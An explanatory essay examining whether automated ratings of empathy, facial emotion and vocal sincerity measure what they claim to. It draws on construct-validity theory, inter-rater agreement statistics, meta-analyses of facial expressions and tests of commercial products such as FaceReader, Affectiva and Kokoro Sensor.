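# Can machine ratings of empathy and sincerity measure what they claim to?

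## What do these systems rate, and what would make a rating valid?

Automated rating of emotion and empathy uses software to score or label human qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as sadness, warmth, sincerity or understanding. It grew out of psychology experiments in the 1960s, in which people matched photographs of faces to emotion words. Computer scientists took up the task in the 1990s under the name affective computing, and companies now sell the results to advertisers who want to know how viewers react to a commercial. Newer systems score written conversation. Some grade volunteers' replies on mental health forums, and others grade chatbots' replies.

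Psychologists call the quality a score is supposed to measure its construct. An empathy score may closely measure empathy, or it may measure something that tends to accompany empathy, such as the length of a reply or the word "sorry". Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, and most of their terms for it apply to software with little change.

### Three kinds of rater

Software that labels faces takes in a photograph or video and returns either a list of muscle movements or a word such as "happy" or "disgusted". In both cases it imitates people who labelled earlier pictures. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces this approach to the psychologist Paul Ekman. For a 1969 study, Ekman and colleagues went through 3,000 posed photographs, kept some that seemed to them to show one pure emotion, and had people in several countries match each picture to one of six emotion words.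 Machine-learning classifiers use the same format, taking in an image and returning one word from a short list. By the end of the 1970s, Ekman and Wallace Friesen had added the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of 44 visible movements called action units. Coders could use it to describe a face before anyone assigned it an emotion, but the work was slow. In a 1992 report of a meeting with computer vision and neural network researchers, whose methods promised to automate the job, Ekman estimated that a minute of facial movement took an hour to code and that a coder needed about 100 hours of training.

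Gratch points out in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* that the labels in current products come from several kinds of people. OpenFace and AFFDEX imitate trained coders of action units. Emoreader's developers used 72,800 pictures of 3,092 actors. Affectiva had human coders mark whether disgust was present in images. In these cases, nobody recorded what the person in the picture felt, and the actors may have felt no emotion at all. Gratch therefore calls most of these products expression recognition, whatever their makers call them. Voice software raises similar problems.

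Text classifiers are also trained to reproduce human labels. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, built one for online forums where a person in distress (the "seeker") posts a message and an untrained volunteer answers. Given the post and the answer, the classifier scores the answer on three components of empathy, with 0 for no communication of the component, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. "Emotional reactions" express warmth or concern, "interpretations" convey an understanding of the seeker's experience, and "explorations" ask about what the seeker has left unsaid. If the seeker writes of an oncoming anxiety attack, "Everything will be fine" counts as a weak emotional reaction and "I feel really sad for you" as a strong one. "Try talking to friends" is only advice and scores 0 on all three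 components. Eight freelancers, whom the researchers trained by phone and on 50 to 100 sample posts, labeled 10,143 pairs of posts and answers. The model reproduced their labels about 80% of the time.

Zhou and Jurgens, in *Condolence and Empathy in Online Communities*, defined empathy differently. Two annotators rated 1,000 condolence replies from Reddit on a scale of 1 to 5, according to how far the writer shared the distressed person's view of how unpleasant the situation was, who was responsible for it, and how much control anyone had over it. The best model accounted for about 30% of the variation in these ratings, but 9% when the researchers withheld the distressed person's comment. The drop makes sense, because whether a reply is empathic depends on what it replies to. However, *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that models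 tend to ignore what the first speaker wrote, even when it is supplied.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write it as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the text, c is the criterion and y is a verdict from an ordered set such as the numbers 1 to 5. Instead of collecting labels, developers describe the quality in the prompt, usually as a rubric, which they can rewrite in a minute. The judge's standard combines that rubric with whatever the model learned about words like "empathic" in its general training. LLM judges are therefore cheap and adaptable, but their standard is harder to trace than that of the forum classifier, whose codebook and number of coders anyone can check.

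### Feeling, display and impression

Suppose Maria writes to her colleague Tom, whose father has just died: "I'm so sorry. You must feel lost without him." A rating of "empathic" or "sincere" could describe what Maria feels as she writes, the message itself, or the impression it makes on Tom. Each gives the rating a different criterion, meaning an outside fact that a valid score should track.

| | Criterion for "empathic" | Criterion for "sincere" |
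|---|---|---|
| Felt | Maria shares Tom's sorrow or grasps his situation. Her own report bears on the sorrow; Tom's account of his feelings shows whether she guessed right. | Her words match what she feels. Only a comparison of the message with her inner state would settle it. |
| Displayed | The words acknowledge Tom's feelings. A trained coder can check this against a codebook. | The message has features that people associate with meaning it, such as personal detail. A coder can count them. |
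| Perceived | Tom feels understood. He can say so. | Tom believes that she meant it. He can say so. |

A message can easily rate high on one row and low on another. Maria might copy the sentence from a website and feel nothing, while a coder gives it full marks and Tom takes comfort from it. Or she might be distraught and manage only "so sorry", which a coder would mark down. Or Tom might have been estranged from his father for years and find her guess presumptuous.

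All three kinds of rater work from the display, and confusion starts when someone reads the score as a fact about what the writer felt or how the recipient took it. Sharma and colleagues call their construct "expressed empathy" and concede in a footnote that it may differ from the empathy seekers perceive. Asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and ethically risky, and they defend the substitute by citing psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes. But their definition of an emotional reaction mentions emotions that the volunteer *experienced* on reading the post, and the eight freelancers had only the text and could not check that.

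Commercial claims can be looser. According to Gratch, Affectiva advertised that it could tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel", but its documentation said the algorithm mimics what an outside observer who didn't know the context would say the face was showing.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that tried, between 1950 and 1954, to settle what research a psychological test needs before publication. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Researchers had usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion. That is enough for an employer who wants to know which applicants will do well and doesn't care what a block-stacking test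 measures. It fails when the quality itself is of interest and no available criterion captures it, which is when Cronbach and Meehl say a test needs construct validation.

Their worked example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support a prediction about sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results fit anxiety rather than ambition, which no single correlation could have shown.

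Cronbach and Meehl also warned that the criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. They imagine checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient "rigid" because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots in a drawing may be just as good a sample of rigidity as straightening the blotter. The warning applies to machine ratings of empathy because developers routinely treat human labels as the truth that the software has to match, though on this view the labels are also a fallible measure.

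The same argument allows for a machine to rate empathy better than the people whose ratings it was trained on. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Thermometers then replaced touch as the standard because their readings corresponded more regularly to melting points and gas pressure. An empathy classifier could in principle replace human raters in the same way, but its scores would have to track outside facts, such as whether clients improve, more closely than human scores do.

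Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a procedure for testing whether measures show the expected pattern of correlations. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait is convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement between measures of traits that ought to differ is discriminant evidence. One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey had published in 1934. Classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's courtesy, but only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The honesty ratings correlated slightly more with that test's scores for courtesy (0.14). The test's low reliability for honesty (0.38) reduces the 0.12 correlation,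 but it does not explain why the correlation between honesty and courtesy ratings was almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings (0.80). A more likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a general good impression of a person influences the ratings of every trait.

Zhou and Jurgens found a comparable problem with empathy when they ran their own model and an earlier one by Buechel and colleagues on the same condolences. The two sets of empathy scores correlated at only 0.34. The researchers then used as a criterion whether the distressed person wrote back with thanks. Replies that scored high on the Buechel model, whose definition leans towards compassion, received thanks more often, while those that scored high on Zhou and Jurgens's own model received thanks less often. Perhaps people go to Reddit for lighter support. Zhou and Jurgens also suggest that deeply empathic replies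 may draw thanks in words missing from the fixed list of phrases they searched for, in which case the criterion is at fault, as with the psychiatrist and the blotter. Either way, a reader can't tell from a high "empathy" score alone what the model measured, partly because definitions of empathy differ.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways a score can fail to measure its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of that quality. Sharma and colleagues criticize earlier text research for this, because it mostly treated empathy as warmth and compassion and left out the understanding of another person's experience. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the quality affects the score. Gratch gives several examples from faces. Lighting alone changes how strongly a program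 reports a lowered brow. In a single frame of video, a mouth saying "cheese" looks identical to a smile. Gratch's group also built a system to judge from expressions whether workers were engaged in a task, and it misclassified Black participants as disengaged more often than white participants.

Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, not to the test itself. So nobody can judge whether software is valid until someone states what its output is supposed to show. McDuff and colleagues, with Affectiva's support, found that viewers' expressions help to predict whether they will like an advertisement, provided the model also includes the type of product and the country. That finding supports using the software with panels of people watching the same video, but not using it to tell a shop that a particular customer is angry.

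Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary to machine learning. Computer scientists mostly judge a model by how well it predicts labels on examples held back from training. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from predictive validity, which is how well a measure predicts relevant facts that were not used to build it. Their clearest example is American software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Similarly, the forum classifier's 80% accuracy measures how well it imitates eight freelancers, not whether their labels capture empathy. Jacobs and Wallach also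 warn that convergent evidence, meaning agreement with another measure, is falsely reassuring if that measure has not been properly validated. This may apply to agreement between two LLM judges that learned from much the same text.

### Agreement between raters

Reliability is the consistency of ratings across raters, occasions or repeated runs. When it is very poor, there is little point in asking whether the ratings are valid. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher whose computed effectiveness was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a swing that no plausible change in his teaching could explain. For empathy labels, researchers usually report agreement between raters, and the obvious way to calculate it can be misleading.

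Take 100 replies and two raters. Both call 80 replies empathic and both call 5 not empathic. They split on the other 15: the first rater alone calls 8 of them empathic, and the second rater alone calls 7 empathic. They agree on 85%, which sounds good. But the first rater said "empathic" 88 times and the second 87 times, and two people who said it that often at random would agree on most replies anyway. They would both say "empathic" on 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, of the replies and both say "not empathic" on 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%, which makes 78.1% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

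κ = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

On the kappa scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The value is low because the two raters agreed on only 5 of the 20 replies that at least one of them called not empathic. If each rater had called about half the replies empathic, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits yes-or-no labels but ignores the size of disagreements on a graded scale. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. Quadratic weights are the square of the distance between two ratings, so on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a gap of one level has a weight of 1 and a gap of two levels has a weight of 4. Suppose two raters each give 45 replies a 0, 30 replies a 1 and 25 replies a 2, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Plain kappa is 0.69 wherever the 20 disagreements fall. Quadratic weighted kappa is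 0.85 if all 20 are between neighbouring levels, spread evenly across the scale, and 0.39 if all 20 are between 0 and 2.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated by pooling all the raters' ratings. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the analyst can choose whether distance on the scale matters. On the 100 replies with 85% agreement, alpha is 0.32, almost the same as kappa, and lopsided data affects it in the same way. Zhou and Jurgens's two annotators were within one point of each other on 91.2% of the condolences, but alpha was only 0.43, even after they had discussed and revised their worst disagreements. Most of the condolences were at the bottom of the scale, so the annotators could often agree by giving a 1. Sharma and colleagues' freelancers did better on their three-level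 scale, with an average kappa of 0.69 between pairs of coders, compared with about 0.60 in earlier work on face-to-face therapy.

None of these statistics shows whether the ratings measure the construct. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between two very similar attempts to measure a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. Two coders with the same training and codebook are about as similar as possible, so their agreement is evidence of reliability. Chen and colleagues, who test whether LLM judges' verdicts change when the construct does, compare a judge that is merely consistent to a thermometer welded to one reading. Human raters can also be consistent without measuring empathy. If two of them rate a reply as empathic whenever it contains the word "sorry", they will agree on every reply and their kappa will be 1, even though they will count "Sorry,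 wrong thread" as empathic and "That must be terrifying" as unempathic. A classifier that learned from their labels would apply the same rule to new replies and have very high accuracy on held-back examples.

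## Does a face or a voice show what a person feels?

Software can read anger from faces only if angry people's faces look different from everyone else's. Most of it relies on basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman championed from the 1960s. Ekman proposed that a few emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each produce a distinctive facial expression that people everywhere share. In the Facial Action Coding System, the expression for happiness combines action units 6 and 12, which raise the cheeks and pull up the corners of the lips. The expression for anger combines a lowered brow, raised and tightened eyelids, and tightened lips.

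Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) note that important early evidence for the theory came from cross-cultural recognition studies, such as Ekman's 1969 photograph-matching experiment. These studies show what people think an angry face looks like, but not how often angry people make that face.

Basic emotion theorists expect the facial expression of an emotion to vary around a prototype, such as a scowl for anger. They attribute larger departures to separate processes, such as social rules about showing anger or a deliberate effort to hide it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, quote Keltner and Cordaro, two researchers in this tradition, who deny any one-to-one match between facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion.

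Critics of the theory think that the variation is much larger and is part of how people express emotion. An angry person usually wants to overcome some obstacle, and whether a scowl, a smile or a laugh helps depends on where she is and who is watching. If a furious employee smiles at her manager, a basic emotion theorist would say that she is masking her anger, while a critic would say that smiling is how she expresses anger in that office. According to the online essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Barrett is arguing against the extreme view that each emotion word corresponds perfectly to an inborn program of behaviour, and Ekman against the extreme view that expressions are purely social convention.

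For anyone choosing software, how often a person's face fails to match their feelings matters more than who is right about the smile, because the camera records a smile either way. Barrett and colleagues therefore set the theoretical dispute aside and asked whether the evidence justifies inferring emotions from faces in practice.

### How often the expected face appears

Someone who sees a scowl and concludes "angry" is estimating the probability that a scowling person is angry. Experiments mostly measure the probability that an angry person scowls, by making people angry and watching their faces. These probabilities can differ greatly. Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it.

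| Criterion | What it requires of a scowl as a sign of anger |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Angry people scowl, and do so more often than chance would produce. |
| Specificity | People who are sad, confused or suffering from indigestion do not. |
| Generalizability | Both patterns hold across studies, settings and populations. |
| Validity | Other evidence, preferably independent of anyone's judgment, confirms that the person was angry. |

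"Reliability" here means how often the expected face accompanies the emotion, not how often raters agree. Doctors call this the sensitivity of a test. Barrett and colleagues, adapting cut-offs from earlier researchers, count 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

In a typical experiment, researchers show participants a film clip or photograph meant to provoke an emotion, ask them how they feel and code their facial movements. Barrett and colleagues took their main figures from a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion, so the link between feeling and expression was weak at best. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.31 and ranged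 from 0.06 to 0.45.

Most studies don't report how often a facial expression appears when the emotion is absent, so its specificity is largely unknown. The Duchenne smile wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the mouth. People can produce it on purpose when they are not happy, though psychologists have long regarded it as a spontaneous sign of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time, and across the two studies contact with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did.

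People come much closer to the prototypes when they pose. Researchers asked students in Canada and Gabon, and in another study students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, to make the faces they believed they made when feeling various emotions. The poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the expected configurations moderately to strongly, well above the rates for spontaneous faces. Barrett and colleagues suggest that poses may reflect people's beliefs about expressions more than their behaviour. If so, a classifier trained on poses learns those beliefs. But skilled posers may not share those beliefs. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes research in which actors portrayed the same emotion with many different faces, and similar faces did not reliably go with the same emotion.

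The fourth criterion, validity, is the hardest to test, because no physical measurement identifies anger. Skin conductance, which tracks sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises with other emotions. Patterns of brain activity that distinguish emotions in one study tend not to reappear in the next. Researchers therefore usually rely on what participants say they feel, although some people struggle to put emotions into words. Infants cannot say what they feel. In a 1983 study, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowl as anger. The babies might equally have been confused, and members of the same team later concluded that such movements showed general distress.

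Low figures could therefore mean that facial expressions are only loosely related to feelings, that researchers measured the feelings badly, or both. Either explanation is a problem for a company that wants to measure feelings from faces. The company can't show that its software is right unless someone can establish what the person felt.

### One set of results, two conclusions

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports three meta-analyses on the six classic emotions. The first included only studies that used the Facial Action Coding System and counted complete expressions. On average, the predicted expression accompanied the emotion in 13% of episodes. The second also included partial expressions and other coding systems, and the average rose to 23%. In the third, the average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion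 and the intensity of the expected expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signals.

These results closely match the figures in Barrett and colleagues' review but do not independently confirm them, because Durán and Fernández-Dols also produced the earlier meta-analysis on which the review relied. The gap between 0.13 and 0.23 means that a program that counts a lowered brow alone as anger will identify more angry people than one that requires the full configuration. It will probably also mislabel more people who are just thinking as angry, since the muscle that lowers the brow becomes active during mental effort.

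Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They calculated that the association was as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had reported across personality and social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded studies that followed the same person through changes in emotion from the main analyses, and studies of amusement from the happiness analysis. They argued that including those studies would make the effects even larger.

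The first exclusion matters more for measurement, since whether amusement counts as happiness is partly a matter of definition. Some people's faces hardly move whatever they feel, so a comparison between people mixes differences in expressiveness with differences in emotion. Comparing the same person's face on different days avoids this problem. Software that has learned one person's habits might therefore do better than the averages suggest, but software analysing a person for the first time would not have this advantage.

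Most of the disagreement comes from judging the same correlations by different standards. Behaviour has many causes, so a correlation of 0.30 is a respectable finding in social psychology and good evidence that emotion is related to facial movement. But it is poor for an instrument meant to measure one person's state. A correlation of 0.30 means that the two measures share 9% of their variation (0.30 squared). If both intensities follow a bell curve, someone whose expression is stronger than average has about a 60% chance of feeling the emotion more strongly than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

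Measurement error explains some of this. If the self-reports and the facial coding each had a reliability (consistency) of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.30 / √(0.70 × 0.70), or about 0.43. That is considerably stronger, but facial expression would still account for less than 20% of the variation in feeling.

### From many faces to one face

A worked example with invented but plausible numbers shows why the two yardsticks give such different answers. Suppose people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and in 5% of their other moments, and are angry 10% of the time. In 1,000 moments, the counts would be:

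| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not angry | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Scowling is six times as common in anger as out of it, and any reasonably large experiment would detect that difference. Yet only 30 of the 75 scowls come from angry people, so

p(anger | scowl) = 30 / 75 = 40%.

If a program reported anger whenever it saw a scowl, 60% of its reports would be wrong, and it would miss 70% of the moments when people were angry. A scowl does raise the probability of anger, from 10% to 40%. The correlation between scowling and anger in the table is 0.28, close to the average that Durán and Fernández-Dols found for intensity. A correlation of that size can be real even when most of the individual judgments based on it are wrong.

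The program's high overall accuracy hides the problem. It is right in 885 of the 1,000 moments, but a program that never reported anger would be right in 900.

How often a scowl means anger also depends heavily on how common anger is. In a laboratory where researchers have angered half of the participants, a scowl means anger 86% of the time. Some companies have experimented with tracking job applicants' faces, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), but few people get angry in a job interview. If anger fills 1% of the moments in an interview, a scowl means anger about 6% of the time. A vendor's accuracy figure from a balanced set of test images is therefore a poor guide to how often the label "angry" will be correct in practice.

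Errors in reading individuals matter less in averages over many people. Suppose a studio shows two versions of a scene, each to a different 10,000 viewers, and 10% of the first audience and 20% of the second feel angry at the crucial moment. With the same scowling rates as before, the studio would count about 750 scowls in the first audience and 1,000 in the second. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 80, so the studio could tell which version made more people angry without knowing which viewers were angry.

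But this works only if angry people scowl equally often in both audiences, and people who aren't angry do too. If the first audience watched with friends and the second watched alone, that difference might change the number of scowls. The judo fighters smiled when they had someone to smile at, which makes this a serious possibility. The dispute about context therefore also affects group averages, though a careful experimenter can keep the setting the same for everyone.

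### Tests on posed faces

FaceReader, a program from the company Noldus, labels the emotion on a face by combining the results of a neural network and a classifier that uses 500 key points. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, tested version 7 on clips of 80 young white adults copying reference pictures of the six classic emotions. The participants practised with a mirror, got feedback after a first attempt, and kept trying until each copy was satisfactory. A certified trainer in the Facial Action Coding System helped to supervise the sessions. FaceReader gave the intended label to 80% of the expressions on average. Earlier versions had scored 90% and 88% on other collections of posed faces.

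These are good results for recognising a prototype, but the participants did not have to feel anything. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion that the reference picture was supposed to show. The coaching also removed much of the natural variation that makes real faces hard to interpret. An 80% score is evidence of how well the software recognises displayed emotion under conditions that favour it.

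Comparisons with muscle activity have the same limit. Kulke, Feyerabend and Schacht (2020), in *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG*, had 20 students imitate happy, angry and neutral photographs. They filmed the students for analysis by Affectiva's software in one session and recorded electrical activity from the muscles that lift the mouth and lower the brow in another. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.79, depending on which of the software's outputs the researchers used. This is convergent evidence that the software measures facial movement, but Kulke and colleagues state that the task did not require the students to feel the emotions.

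In that experiment, the software was inconsistent even at measuring what faces displayed. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average score for joy was 68 when students imitated happy faces, but its average score for anger was only 9 when they imitated angry ones. The anger score still distinguished the angry condition from the neutral one, where it averaged 0.1. But a user who took 9 out of 100 literally would conclude that almost nobody was displaying anger.

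Programs detect facial movements, or "action units", less accurately in everyday images. Barrett and colleagues report that the programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit, front-facing pictures. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. A stricter measure called F1, which combines the share of real movements that a program finds with the share of its detections that are right, was below 0.65 out of 1. The programs may have improved since then. Better detection would remove one source of error, but even a program that detected every lowered brow could not reliably identify anger, because people often scowl when they aren't angry and are often angry without scowling.

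A recent test of a commercial product suggests that negative expressions are still hard for software to recognize, even when people hold them for the camera. Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, asked 40 healthy young Japanese adults to make a positive, a neutral and a negative face for 30 seconds each. The developer reports training and testing the software on more than 14 million videos from 90 countries. Agreement between the software and the instructed expression was excellent for telling positive faces from neutral ones (kappa = 0.83), but statistically indistinguishable from chance for telling negative faces from neutral ones (kappa = 0.15). When participants repeated the task half an hour later, the software's two sets of results for negative versus neutral faces agreed with a kappa of only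 0.36.

The same experiment suggests that asking people whether software is right can give misleading results. For 85% of the negative recordings, participants agreed that the software's result matched the emotion they had meant to express, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.15. Seeing the software's answer first probably made them more inclined to accept it. It would be better to record each participant's answer before showing them the software's.

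### Tests against what people say they feel

To find out whether software detects feeling, researchers have to produce a feeling and then compare the software's output with something other than the face. In *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023) did this with 121 participants and an older version of FaceReader. One group saw pictures of friends, lovers and babies while listening to Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik*. Another saw pictures of victims of war, famine and disaster with the theme from *Schindler's List*. A third saw neutral scenes and heard crowd noise. Afterwards, participants rated how well 16 adjectives, such as "happy", "gloomy" and "content", described their mood.

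The self-reports followed the intended moods, but FaceReader's valence score, which runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), showed no effect of the mood procedure.

One possible explanation is that the participants weren't happy or sad and just gave the answers that the music seemed to call for. The researchers had anticipated this, and had half of the participants rate how positive or negative each picture was as they watched, while the other half only watched. Both halves saw the same pictures, so if people were only reporting the mood that the pictures suggested, the two halves should have given the same answers. But the gap between the happy and sad groups was smaller among those who had rated the pictures. Moulds and colleagues take this as evidence that the self-reports at least partly reflected real differences in mood.

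The experiment found no effect on FaceReader's measurements, but it could have missed a small one, because only 99 participants, about 33 for each mood, agreed to video recording and could be filmed. The moods were also mild, and people looking at pictures on a screen may have little reason to move their faces. However, people looking at screens are among the software's main subjects, so the same problem may arise in its ordinary use.

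FaceReader did better in other experiments that Moulds and colleagues describe. In one, valence scores changed reliably within the same person when a surprising picture interrupted a run of neutral ones, mainly because of a few very expressive participants. In another, FaceReader detected positive reactions to pictures as dependably as electrodes on the face did, and its scores correlated with participants' own ratings of how pleasant the pictures were. But it could not distinguish reactions to unpleasant and neutral pictures. Together with the Kokoro Sensor results, this suggests that the software is most useful for detecting smiles and pleasure and weakest at detecting anger and distress, which an employer or a clinic might most want to find.

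Testing software against an actor's instructions or viewers' labels shows only how well it identifies displayed or perceived emotion. Comparing its ratings with people's own reports gives evidence about felt emotion, and the software has done worse on these comparisons than on tests with posed expressions.

### Voices and models that take in context

Voice software needs the same kinds of evidence. A caller may speak loudly because she is angry or because the line is bad. High accuracy on actors' voices or listeners' labels would not show that a classifier can distinguish the two. To show that it detects anger, developers would have to compare its scores with what callers said they felt, using calls in which anger is about as rare as in ordinary use.

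Multimodal language models, which accept images or sound along with text, could in principle overcome part of the objection about context. A face classifier uses only the lowered brow, but a multimodal model can also use the spreadsheet on the desk and the words "hang on, let me check that" to infer that the person is concentrating. In the worked example, this might prevent many of the 45 false alarms, in which a person scowled but wasn't angry. It would help with the 70 angry moments that had no scowl only if the words, the voice or the situation showed signs of anger.

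Context also makes such a model harder to test. A model shown a video of a man who has just lost his job may answer "sad" because people who lose their jobs are usually sad, and it will often be right without using his face or voice. A tester can check for this by giving the model a written description of the situation instead of the video. If accuracy barely drops, the model has been estimating how people generally feel in that situation, and it will fail on a man who hated his job and is relieved to have lost it.

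## Can a machine tell whether a person is sincere?

A person is sincere when what they express matches what they feel, believe or intend. Philosophers usually explain sincerity through speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or apologising. John Searle, who developed this theory in the 1960s, held that each kind of speech act expresses a particular state of mind. A statement expresses a belief, a request expresses a wish, a promise expresses an intention and an apology expresses regret. His sincerity condition is that the speaker is actually in that state. Zhang, Weninger and colleagues (2016), in *Sincerity and Deception in Speech*, describe this as the prevailing view among philosophers.

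Someone who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to has still made a promise, though an insincere one, and the lender can hold him to it. A sincere statement can also be false. A witness who misremembers a red car as blue is sincere but wrong, whereas if she remembers that it was red and says "blue" to protect a friend, she is lying. Lies are easier to study than insincere apologies because an experimenter can arrange the facts and so know what the speaker knows. No comparable fact settles whether someone who says "I'm sorry" feels any regret.

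Perceived sincerity, a listener's impression that the speaker means what they say, differs from actual sincerity. Listeners may doubt an honest person or believe a practised liar. Perceived sincerity is also much easier to measure, because researchers only have to ask listeners.

### A competition to score apologies

In 2016, the speech technology conference INTERSPEECH held a competition that included a "Sincerity Sub-Challenge". *The INTERSPEECH 2016 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2016) describes the recordings, which grew out of a New York art installation called "A Sincere Apology". Thirty-two people read six sentences aloud, including "Sorry", "I am sorry for everything I have done to you" and a polite refusal of a generous offer. They read each sentence in four styles: monotone, with varied pitch, slowly and fast. This produced 911 usable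 recordings, about 72 minutes of speech.

Between 13 and 19 listeners rated each recording from 0 (not sincere at all) to 4 (extremely sincere). Baird, Coutinho and colleagues, who later published the collection, report in *Sincerity in Acted Speech* (2019) that the raters were volunteers aged 18 to 22 who were asked, "How sincere was the apology you just heard?" The researchers put each listener's ratings on a common scale, so that generous and harsh raters counted equally, and then averaged the ratings for each recording. The competition treated this average as the correct answer.

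The competing systems had to predict the listeners' sincerity ratings from the sound. They were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if a system puts the recordings in the same order as the listeners did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The organisers' own system used 6,373 acoustic measurements. It was trained on 22 of the speakers and scored 0.602 on the other 10. Gosztolya, Grósz and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the Sincerity of Apologies in Speech*, reached 0.626 by combining a neural network with a second model of pitch, loudness and timing.

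In their preliminary tests on the training speakers, the lengths of individual speech sounds alone gave a correlation of 0.440, compared with 0.474 for the organisers' full set of measurements. So the listeners' ratings probably depended a good deal on pace, and the speakers were reading fast or slowly because the researchers had told them to.

A system with a perfect score of 1 would rank the apologies exactly as the average listener did. It would not show whether the speakers felt remorse, because nobody had asked them what they felt. They had no reason to feel sorry, since they were in a recording booth apologising to nobody for things they hadn't done. By Searle's standard, it is doubtful that any of the 911 recordings was a sincere apology, or even an apology.

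Baird and colleagues also sorted the recordings into two classes, "sincere" if the adjusted rating was above zero and "not sincere" otherwise. Slightly more than half fell in the sincere class. But zero was the average rating, so this method would put roughly half of almost any collection in that class, even if every speaker were faking. The best system sorted about 79% of the recordings correctly under one way of dividing the speakers and about 70% under the division used in the competition.

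These scores could help someone predict how an apology will sound. A company could use them to coach its chief executive before a press conference, and a higher score would be evidence that the apology would now sound more sincere to listeners like the volunteers. But a parole board that treated the same score as a measure of remorse would be rewarding good delivery. Baird and colleagues note that someone who gives a convincing apology may feel no moral responsibility.

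The competition also had a deception task, for which the truth was known. Some students played impostors and "stole" an exam key from a computer in a university office, while others fetched a leaflet from the same office. An animated character on a screen then interviewed all of them, and the thieves had to lie about the theft. Of the 1,555 recorded answers, 28% were lies. The organisers' system scored 68.3%, which is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of truths it recognised. Guessing would score 50%. Some of this success may have come from differences between the questions, because every lie was an answer about the theft, while many of the truthful answers were about the student's background.

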